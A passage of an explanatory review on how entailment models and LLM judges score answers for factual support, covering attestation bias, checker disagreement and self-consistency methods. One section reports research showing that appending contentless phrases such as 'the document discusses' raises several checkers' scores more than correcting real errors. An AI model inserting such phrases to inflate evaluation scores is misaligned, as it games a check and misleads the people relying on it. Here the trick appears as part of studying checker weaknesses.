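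All these figures measure agreement about whether an answer matches the reference. Balamurali and Cheng's judges were three graduate students in computer science and two high-school students. They could mark medical answers because the task required no medical knowledge. If a reference named the wrong drug, the judges and the NLI model would both mark the right drug as wrong, and the agreement rate would not fall.

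The creators of the dataset that Yao and Barbosa used had already removed questions with outdated reference answers. That makes sense for testing a scoring method, but people who apply the method to an older test set may not do the same. Reference answers can also be incomplete. In the table of 300 mistakes above, the verifier accepted 80 answers that the datasets marked wrong, and the researchers blamed the list of approved answers for 49 of these.

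The method is still in use. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a study of removing specific knowledge from language models, uses an NLI model to compare the models' answers with reference answers. It also reports that human evaluators checked the NLI model's outputs in English, Chinese, German, Turkish and Russian. Agreement with a reference works well here because the researchers want to know whether a model still gives a particular answer.

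### How long texts get a single score

NLI models learned mostly from pairs of single sentences, while sources and answers can run to many pages. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues also published in 2023, is a widely used way around this. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the program first splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. A model then scores every sentence against every chunk. The program keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these across the answer:

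$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \, a(c_j, h_i)$$

Here $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the sentences of the answer, $c_j$ is a chunk of the source, and $a(c_j, h_i)$ is the probability that the chunk supports the sentence.

Taking the highest score makes sense because a sentence usually needs support from only one place. But a sentence that combines facts from two distant chunks may get a low score from both. A sentence can also score too high when a source corrects itself. If a news report gives an early death toll of 12 and, several pages later, a confirmed toll of 15, a sentence that puts the toll at 12 gets a high score from the early chunk. The program then ignores the later chunk, which contradicts the sentence.

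The averaging step can hide a false sentence. The scores in this table are invented for illustration:

| Answer | Sentence scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, both true | 0.88 and 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Ten sentences, one false | nine at 0.98, one at 0.03 | 0.885 | 0.03 |
| Thirty sentences, one false | twenty-nine at 0.98, one at 0.03 | 0.948 | 0.03 |

Both answers with a false sentence score higher than the short answer that is entirely true. With these numbers, a false sentence lowers the average by 0.95 divided by the number of sentences, so it lowers a longer answer's score less. An average of 0.948 is badly misleading if the answer explains how to take a medicine and the false sentence gives the dose.

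An evaluator could use the lowest sentence score instead, but then a single error by the scoring model can give a good answer a low score. Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore's rating of one correct sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft". If the model wrongly gave low scores to 5% of supported sentences, independently of one another, an answer with twenty supported sentences would have a 64% chance of containing at least one such error.

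Labelling a whole answer at once has a similar drawback, which Canby and colleagues point out: one small contradiction is enough to turn the label to "not entailment", even if the source supports everything else. They built test cases from biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia biographies as premises. For the actor Lanny Flaherty, the model's text gave the right profession but the wrong date of birth. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the language models they tested averaged 80% balanced accuracy on such pairs when they also received the specific question, such as when Flaherty was born, and 59% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%. About 16% of the labels in this test may be wrong, according to a small manual check, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

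It is therefore better to report a result for each sentence or atomic claim, and the number that failed. An average can still help compare two systems over thousands of answers of similar length.

### True statements that the source lacks

A model may add something true that the source doesn't contain, and even a correct entailment score for it will then be low.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested whether language models can recognise such additions. They took correct summaries of news articles and inserted a short description after a name. For Belfast, the true description was "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one was "a city in America". Their test set has 501 summaries with a true insertion, 410 with a false one and 425 with none.

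The language models did badly at sorting the summaries into these three groups. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The best result was 0.50, when GPT-4o could look for evidence first in the article and then in a separate collection of facts. Qi and colleagues also read 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 63% of them, the model had put the summary in the group with no insertion, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the article supported the description.

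Such a judge's scores depend partly on what the model learned in training. This could bring its verdicts closer to the truth when what it learned is correct, but an evaluator can no longer tell whether a high score means that the source supports a claim or that the training data contained something similar.

Qi and colleagues inserted the descriptions themselves, so their data don't show how often models add true material on their own. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by older and newer language models, including GPT-5, and searched the web for anything that the document did not support. In the definitions below, $D$ is the document, $E$ is world knowledge from outside it, $h$ is the sentence, and $\models$ means "entails".

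| Class | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \models h$, and everything in $h$ has a direct equivalent in $D$ | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | $D \models h$, but $D$ leaves part of $h$ unstated | 13% |
| Out-dependent | $D \not\models h$, but $D$ and $E$ together entail $h$ | 9% |
| Fabricated | $D$ does not contradict $h$, but $D$ and $E$ together do not entail it | 12% |
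| Contradicting | $D \models \neg h$ | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings fall into different classes | Under 1% |

An ideal NLI model would give low scores to the out-dependent, fabricated and contradicting sentences, which make up about 24% of the total. Annotators used outside sources to confirm sentences that make up 9% of the total, so at least three in eight of the low-scoring sentences would be true. The share could be higher, because annotators labeled a sentence fabricated if they could not confirm it, even if it was true.

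In 2020, by contrast, Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of what summarisers added from outside the article was false. The two studies used different documents and counted different things, but the change is in the direction one would expect as models learn more facts. It is clearest for GPT-5, where 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicting and 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. A strict entailment test of GPT-5's summaries would therefore flag more true sentences than false ones.

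### When support is a matter of interpretation

The line between "supported" and "needs outside knowledge" is often unclear. One document that Ding and colleagues used says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus in 1963 became the youngest person to wear a green jacket and "collected his sixth in 1986". A summary of the document credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans would probably consider that sentence supported because they know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a reader who doesn't follow golf would not. Ding and colleagues put it in the out-dependent class.

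The original definition of entailment allowed annotators to assume common knowledge, and in this example the judgment depends on whose knowledge counts as common. An NLI model could reasonably score the Nicklaus sentence high or low, and neither score would be evidence about whether Nicklaus won six times.

Fewer disputes come from ambiguous wording. Another summary describes a chemical plant that had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Ding and colleagues keep both labels for such sentences instead of forcing annotators to choose.

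The language models that Ding and colleagues tested as judges rarely recognised either kind of unclear case. They mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as supported, which fits with GPT-4o's mistakes on the Belfast-style insertions. The judges did better when the researchers accepted only sentences labelled as explicitly supported. GPT-5, given the web pages that the annotators had saved, put more than 60% of the sentences in this category, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. So a high score is most reliable for sentences that closely restate the source.

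### Sources about a different person, place or time

In the standard NLI datasets, annotators assume that the premise and the hypothesis describe the same situation, an assumption called reference determinacy. One SNLI pair has the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction, which is right only if both sentences are about the same road at the same moment, since otherwise they are unrelated.

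The assumption is reasonable for captions of a single photograph, but a search engine can return passages about someone or something else. To study such cases, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, took claims from two fact-checking datasets, searched a July 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and ran a widely used NLI model on the sentences they found. They then hand-labelled a sample of 1,143 claim-sentence pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong page but the model still predicted entailment or contradiction.

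They found that 905 of the 1,143 pairs were neutral and another 135 were ambiguous, because a reader couldn't tell whether the two texts were about the same thing. Only 37 were real entailments and 66 real contradictions, so at most 103 of the model's labels were clearly right. The model labelled one pair a contradiction although the claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal and the sentence was about rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place.

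Newly trained models also did poorly on these pairs. One trained on five NLI datasets was right in 26% of the cases where it predicted entailment and 16% of those where it predicted contradiction. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now an old model, was right in 57% and 37%. The rates would be higher on ordinary search results, because Chen, Malaviya and colleagues chose pairs that a similar model had already misclassified.

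They think the training data are part of the cause. When they removed entailment and contradiction pairs whose sentences shared few words, the newly trained model recognised 69% of the neutral pairs instead of 54%. People have trouble with these pairs too. In a sample of SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people, nearly half left it unclear whether the two sentences were about the same thing, and people chose "neutral" more often for those pairs.

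An earlier entailment dataset, *PropSegmEnt* (2022), was designed to avoid the problem. Annotators read the surrounding document and decided for themselves whether the two texts referred to the same things. The dataset has few contradictions, and *PropSegmEnt* suggests that one reason may be that it is hard to establish whether texts in real documents refer to the same things.

Rewriting the source sentence so that it stands alone, as in the Ted Danson example, helps with part of this problem. One claim in the 2025 study is that Sabbir Khan debuted as a film director in 2001, and the Wikipedia sentence begins "In 2009 he made his directorial debut". The sentence contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan and is irrelevant otherwise. Replacing the pronoun with a name resolves the ambiguity if the rewriting program picks the right name. Dates also need to be made explicit, because a sentence about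 "the current champion" can support a claim about the wrong year.

### Wrong and outdated sources

A source can be about the right subject and still be wrong, like the invented note that dated the Eiffel Tower to 1899. A source can also go out of date. A 2018 article that calls Mike Pence the vice president of the United States still entails that he is, and the claim's entailment score against that article did not change when he left office in January 2021.

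Research on faithfulness provides little evidence of how often this happens, because researchers usually set the problem aside. Ding and colleagues assume that the document and outside knowledge do not contradict each other, and they removed documents that contradicted themselves. Qi and colleagues assume that news articles are correct, and say they did not explore summaries that are faithful but false. These choices are sensible for a study of faithfulness, but a detector's accuracy on such a test does not show how well it would find false claims when some sources are wrong.

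Ding and colleagues told their annotators to treat a quotation with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may present the quoted claim as fact even if the speaker was wrong. Dagan and colleagues' annotators treated the government's claim about obesity similarly.

### How likely is a supported claim to be true?

Suppose that an NLI model has correctly judged that a source supports a claim. Let $s$ be the chance that the source is right on this point, and let $f$ be the chance that a claim drawn from a wrong source is true anyway. If the source is right, the claim is true because it follows from something true. Adding the two cases gives:

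$$P(\text{true}) = s \cdot 1 + (1 - s) \cdot f = s + (1 - s)f$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the chance is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$. It falls to 0.60 if the source is right only half the time and $f$ stays the same. Only a better source can raise either figure. A better NLI model can't, because the formula already assumes that the model's judgement is correct.

The value of $f$ depends mainly on how specific the claim is. The note with the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower also supports "Workers completed the tower in the nineteenth century", which is true. Vague claims are often true despite such an error in the source, but an exact date or amount rarely is. For exact claims, $f$ is therefore close to zero and the chance of truth is roughly $s$.

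A source's general reputation is a poor estimate of $s$. An encyclopedia might be right in 99% of its statements but less reliable on recent events or disputed figures, which may be what users most want to check. For anything that changes over time, $s$ also falls as the source ages.

The formula assumes that any claim entailed by a correct source is true, but the working definition only requires that the hypothesis is most likely true. If 5% of the inferences from a correct source turn out to be false, the first term drops from 0.9 to 0.855 and the total to 0.875. An answer also usually contains several claims. If ten claims each had an independent 0.92 chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.43. Errors in a source often occur together, so the real chance could be higher.

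The same formula works for a reference answer only if the reference is the premise, with $s$ as the chance that the reference is right. When the model's answer is the premise, a correct reference doesn't guarantee that the answer's extra details are right, such as the founding date of Canberra in the earlier example.

How well the score finds errors also depends on how often *unsupported* claims are true. In Ding and colleagues' data as a whole, at least 38% of them were true, well below 92%, so a low score would be a useful warning sign. In GPT-5's summaries, roughly 70% were true, counting the few ambiguous sentences as true. With a source that is right 90% of the time, a supported claim from such a model would be only moderately more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

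## How reliable are the models that produce the score?

Most of the labels discussed so far are those a perfect NLI model would give. Real models misjudge support even when they have the right premise. The public benchmark LLM-AggreFact tests this judgement on claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in November 2026, the system with the best average result accepted about 82% of the supported claims and rejected about 77% of the unsupported ones.

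Checkers, meaning NLI models and other systems that judge whether a source supports a claim, tend to err in favour of claims that reuse the source's wording. Language models used as checkers also tend to err in favour of claims that match what they learned in training. Both biases can make a score look more informative about truth than it is.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Some features of NLI training pairs predict the label without showing whether one text follows from the other. For example, people asked to write a contradiction often negate something, so a model can learn to associate "not" or "nobody" with contradiction. Researchers look for such shortcuts by hiding the premise. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess, but in 2018 Poliak et al. and Gururangan et al. separately showed that models could do much better on SNLI and other datasets.

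The problem remains when language models write the pairs. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) used three language models to recreate part of SNLI. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses then chose the right label 86% to 96% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels. A model could therefore succeed on such data without reading the premise. Most NLI models probably do use the premise, and the paper cites earlier work that found they do.

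Another shortcut is to treat shared words as evidence of entailment. "The manager who thanked the driver resigned" contains the words "the driver resigned", but means that the manager resigned. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test set of pairs designed to mislead models that rely on this shortcut. The models of that time did badly on it, and more recent checkers still show a milder form of the weakness.

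### Attestation bias

A large language model's training text can also bias its entailment judgments. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* that models affirm entailment more readily when the hypothesis is familiar from that text. They call this attestation bias.

They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in three steps:

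1. They asked the model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered "true".
2. They replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
3. They asked whether the new premise entailed the hypothesis. It almost never should, although a manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were entailments by accident.

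The three models wrongly predicted entailment 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as often, respectively, when the hypothesis was attested.

Names seem to trigger the memories. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in real entailments, which made the statements unfamiliar without changing the logic. For example, "India exports tons of rice" became "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with obscure substitutes and 55.3% with famous ones.

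They also compared pairs where the bias favours the right label with pairs where it favours the wrong one. On their scale, random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. The gap was sometimes smaller, as when PaLM's score fell from 87.1 to 83.4 on the dataset from Dagan and colleagues' entailment challenge.

Models also rely on how common words are. Specific terms often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run", and general terms tend to be more common, so a model can often guess the direction of entailment from word frequency alone. With names masked and random premises, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to predict entailment wrongly when the hypothesis used the more common expression. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that training on NLI data made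 models rely on frequency even more.

### Does attestation bias persist?

Models still predict entailment more often when the hypothesis is attested, although the strongest models tested recently show much less of this bias. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, repeated the random-premise test on four open models (two versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1). The rate of entailment predictions was between 19 and 33 points higher for attested hypotheses than for unattested ones. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the difference to between 14 and 23 points.

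They then trained the models on pairs that are logically valid but describe invented events, such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". This reduced the difference to between 6 and 13 points. The training teaches a model that a premise can support a conclusion that contradicts what the model has learned.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar conflict in language models that compare answers with a reference answer. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and told 13 models to judge by the reference provided. Each model judged one answer that matched the wrong reference and one that matched the original. A model that judged by the truth instead would get both wrong and score 0%, while one that rejected every answer would score 50%.

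These are the results for five of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with correct reference | Accuracy with wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

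SciQ produced the largest drops for most judges, and plausible wrong references caused smaller drops than random ones. The judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the reference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its drop on these questions from 48.7 points to 66.2, so the thinking models' advantage doesn't seem to come from step-by-step prompting alone.

The same conflict can arise with source documents. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia-based documents and altered versions containing false claims. With the original documents, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the document was altered and the unsupported summary was true, the rate rose to 3.1%. This is still rare, but the comparison was easy because the summaries in each pair differed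 on the same point that had been altered in the document.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) reports that stronger models follow long chains of reasoning through tables better than weaker models do, but still lose accuracy when they answer questions about tables that contradict well-known facts.

### Why biased scores can look like truth detection

As the previous section noted, a judge that relies on what it learned in training can come closer to the truth when that knowledge is correct. Attestation bias should have the same effect, but only on subjects where the checker's knowledge is reliable. These studies did not test this directly.

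Given the invented note that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899, a model with a strong attestation bias might reject "1899" and accept the correct date, 1889, which would impress an evaluator who knew the right date. If the same model checked a wrong completion date in an internal report about a warehouse, it would not have memorized the correct date and would accept the wrong one.

Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Judges ignored the reference more often when the conflicting answer was a famous person, and less often for facts that change quickly. A test made up of old, stable facts about famous subjects would therefore make a checker look most reliable, but the facts users most need to check are often recent, local or private.

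A model's bias towards familiar claims can also make its scores misleading. For example, if the model learned the myth that Einstein failed mathematics from its training text, the bias would raise the myth's entailment score even when the source denies it.

### Scores that rise without new information

Ramprasad and Wallace also examined how far other irrelevant features affect scores. They tested six checkers:

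- QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers;
- SummaC-Conv, which uses an NLI model;
- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which use models trained for evaluation or for comparing texts;
- GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate consistency.

First, they trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from six simple features, including how many word pairs and names the summary shares with its source. They then called a test example "easy" if the network was confidently right about it and "hard" if it was confidently wrong. All six checkers did worse on the hard examples, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped the most.

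This suggests that the checkers use similar cues, but it doesn't show how well those cues predict the scores, because the network was trained on the human labels. The drop may also occur because hard examples need more careful reading, or because some have the wrong human label, which would make a good checker seem to fail on them.

In a second, more direct experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries, such as "the document discusses", and added them to other summaries. They also tried adding a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Neither addition gives the reader any information about the subject.

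On their own, the phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries, on average, with SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Added to the end of a summary, they raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely moved. The researchers picked the following examples to illustrate the effect, so most of the increases are larger than average:

| Checker | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
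|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Averaging may explain part of this, since AlignScore averages over sentences and the average of 0.33 and 0.93 is 0.63. But it can't explain why an empty phrase scores 0.93. A news article rarely mentions its own summary, so an accurate NLI model should label the phrase neutral.

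The increases were about as large as those from correcting a real error. They were often larger than the difference in score between summaries by small models, such as Llama 7B, and those by GPT-4 or Gemini. SummaC-Conv did not give higher scores when people corrected mistakes, so with that checker, adding the empty phrase would raise a summary's score more than fixing its errors.

Rewording a summary without changing its meaning could also lower its score. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a negation replaced an equivalent phrase, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed".

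### Checkers that disagree with each other

An overall accuracy figure can hide these differences. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck) on the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They split one dataset into its four parts, making 14 in all.

LLM-AggreFact ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The two best checkers, GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck, averaged 76.2% and 77.4%. But they often flagged different claims as unsupported. They agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged in 5 of the 14 datasets, and on fewer than 65% in 9 of the 14.

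The models can also make opposite kinds of errors. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but with almost the reverse rates.

This matters when an evaluator uses a checker to estimate how often a language model makes unsupported claims. Let $u$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $a$ the share of supported claims the checker accepts, and $r$ the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The checker will then report this share as unsupported:

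$$\text{reported share} = u \cdot r + (1 - u)(1 - a)$$

About a fifth of ExpertQA's claims are unsupported. With $u = 0.2$, $a = 0.68$ and $r = 0.53$, the reported share is 36%. Swapping the values of $a$ and $r$ raises it to 51%. Both checkers would greatly overstate the share of unsupported claims, and someone comparing the two figures might conclude that they came from different language models.

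Godbole and Jia found that, on a set of summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points, while one version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2 points. The errors were larger for the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, which GPT-4 Turbo underestimated by 18.3 points and MiniCheck overestimated by 21.2 points.

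The checkers were somewhat more reliable at ranking language models. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs it compared, and Bespoke-MiniCheck misjudged 20%. In these cases the checker either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. No checker reversed a significant difference.

The checkers were all too lenient with unsupported claims that copied much of the source's wording, and too strict with supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording overlapped most with the source. A model that copies a passage and changes one number may therefore score better than one that explains the passage correctly in its own words.

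Checkers that split a long source into chunks were also too strict with claims that drew on distant parts of it. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on whole documents and then on 500-token chunks. When chunking separated words that a claim shared with the document, the verdict changed from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of such claims on 8 of 11 datasets. It changed from unsupported to supported for fewer than 5% on every dataset.

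A few human labels can correct some of the misestimates. On answers to web search questions, Bespoke-MiniCheck's estimates of the rate of unsupported claims were off by an average of 14.4 points. Choosing the cut-off score that best matched the labelled rate for one language model reduced the average error for the other models to 3.4 points, but choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy increased it to 20.2 points.

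### Errors in the human labels

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) give reasons to doubt this for summaries of more than one sentence. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but they suspected that annotators often call a summary faithful when only most of it is faithful.

The datasets have one label per summary, so Zhang and colleagues used five language models to judge each sentence as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported). For each summary, they then calculated the lowest sentence score, which follows the strict rule, and the average, which gives partial credit. If annotators follow the strict rule and the models judge sentences accurately enough, the human labels should correlate better with the lowest score than with the average.

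For all five judges, the labels on two of the four benchmarks correlated better with the average score than with the lowest score. With the most accurate judge on HaluEval, for example, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest score. On the other two benchmarks, the average correlated better for only three of the five judges.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm changes the lowest score completely. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes their test could tolerate, checked a sample of sentences by hand, and found that every judge was accurate enough. The calculation assumes that errors in different sentences are independent, which is probably not quite true.

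More direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence. One of the researchers reread the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Summaries labelled faithful that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
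| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The samples are small, and the 40% figure is the least reliable because the software often split that benchmark's texts into fragments. The HaluEval result is harder to dismiss. If the reviewed summaries are typical, about one in eight HaluEval summaries labelled faithful contains an unsupported sentence.

A checker loses points for finding an error that is missing from the labels and gains points for overlooking it. Mistakes in the labels therefore account for some of the measured gap between checkers and people, and a lenient checker may rank higher than it should.

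### How well the best current checkers do

Much of this evidence concerns small or old models, and some other models did better. The empty phrases had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 mostly followed references that contradicted its stored knowledge. But the averages on LLM-AggreFact have improved only slowly. In November 2026, nimble-v4-max, a model with 27 billion parameters, had the best published result on the leaderboard, 79.5%. That is about two points above Bespoke-MiniCheck's average in Godbole and Jia's study, though the comparison is rough because the study mainly used the benchmark's validation data.

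Hobbs and Hinson report the same figure, 79.5%, for GauntletScore, which combines the judgements of three commercial models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. They founded the company that sells it, but they have published its verdict on each of the 29,320 test claims so that others can check the result. On a sample of 2,992 claims, they also tested each of the three models alone:

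| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A, a fast commercial model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B, a fast commercial model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C, a general frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The difference between GauntletScore and Reader C is not statistically significant. The two fast models miss about a third of the unsupported claims. Reader C misses about a fifth, but it also wrongly rejects about a fifth of the supported ones. Someone checking a medical leaflet might prefer Reader C, and someone with little time to review false alarms might prefer Reader A.

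Results also vary widely by dataset. The leading systems score about 90% on REVEAL, which consists of steps in models' reasoning, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, where guessing would get 50%. Since all the leading systems do badly on ExpertQA, the scores may be partly due to errors in its labels.

Checkers are much more dependable when they agree. Readers A and B were both confident that 5,911 of the test claims were supported, and people had labeled 98.7% of these as supported, compared with 78% of all claims in the test set. But this method settles only a fifth of the claims and leaves the harder ones for another model or a person.

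Giving a judge better material may also help more than using a bigger model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three language-model judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, and found that the material a judge was shown mattered more than the choice of judge. A small program based on entailment matched a language model at finding errors in text that was supposed to follow a source.

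None of these percentages measures how often a checker correctly judges whether a statement is true. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as deciding whether a given context supports a statement, so "grounded factuality" here means faithfulness to that context. Its stated focus does not include whether models answer correctly from memory.

### How checking errors affect the chance of truth

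The previous section estimated that a supported claim is true 92% of the time if the source is right on 90% of points and support is judged perfectly. We can use GauntletScore's average rates on the full test set, 81.9% and 77.2%, to estimate how much a realistic checker changes that figure.

Take 1,000 claims and suppose, as in Ding and colleagues' data, that the source supports 760 of them and that 38% of the other 240 are true anyway. The checker accepts about 622 supported claims and 55 unsupported ones, and rejects the remaining 138 and 185. This gives the following chances that a claim is true:

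| Verdict | Perfect checker | Realistic checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 92% | 88% |
| Rejected | 38% | 61% |

Supported claims greatly outnumber unsupported ones, so the checker's mistakes hardly affect the reliability of its acceptances but make its rejections far less reliable. An editor who deleted every claim this checker rejects would remove more true statements than false ones.

The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of whether a claim is true. Attestation bias would violate that assumption. On familiar subjects, a biased checker would be more likely to accept an unsupported claim if it is true, so its verdicts would correlate with truth more strongly than these figures suggest.

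## Does agreement among a model's own answers show that they are true?

Agreement among a model's answers is good evidence that they are true only when the model's mistakes tend to differ from one another. Many do, so comparing answers exposes a good share of them. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the same agreement score as one that is right every time.

When the premise and the hypothesis are both answers from the same language model, the comparison uses no outside facts, so even a perfect NLI model can only detect whether the answers agree. The approach is attractive because it needs no documents, reference answers or access to the language model's internals.

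The answers can differ because a language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it takes less probable ones more often.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, describe several ways to check a passage against other passages by the same model. The version that uses an NLI model has four steps:

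1. The language model writes its main answer at temperature 0.
2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. The NLI model takes one of these passages as the premise and one sentence of the main answer as the hypothesis, and computes a contradiction score.
4. The program repeats this for all 20 passages and averages the scores.

For sentence $r_i$ and sampled passages $S^1, \dots, S^N$, the result is

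$$\text{score}(r_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_C}}$$

where $z_E$ and $z_C$ are the NLI model's raw numbers for entailment and contradiction when $S^n$ is the premise. A score near 1 marks the sentence as probably false.

The formula leaves out the raw number for neutral, which matters when a passage doesn't mention the point. Suppose the raw numbers for entailment, neutral and contradiction are −2, 4 and −1. A softmax over all three would give neutral a probability of 0.99, but this formula gives a contradiction score of 0.73. A passage can therefore count against a detail that it never mentions. This may help detect invented details, which seldom recur, but it can also penalise a true detail that the model includes in only some of its answers.

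To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained an error. The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of flagged sentences that are correctly flagged, averaged over all cut-offs. The last column gives the correlation with human scores for whole passages.

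| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| NLI, with GPT-3's other passages as premises | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| NLI, with a Wikipedia paragraph as premise | 91.2 | 71.6 | 0.79 |

The score of 92.5 is less impressive given that guessing gets 73.0. Some of GPT-3's passages were also entirely made up, which made the task easier. When the researchers excluded those passages and looked only for major errors, the NLI version scored 45.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

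A single paragraph from an outside source, Wikipedia, did better than 20 of the model's own passages on two of the three measures. The gain was larger when a language model judged support instead of an NLI model. In that case, using Wikipedia raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.86. All these results concern a version of GPT-3 that is now outdated.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it on more models and subjects. The program samples several answers to a question, usually ten. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, and computes the entropy of the groups:

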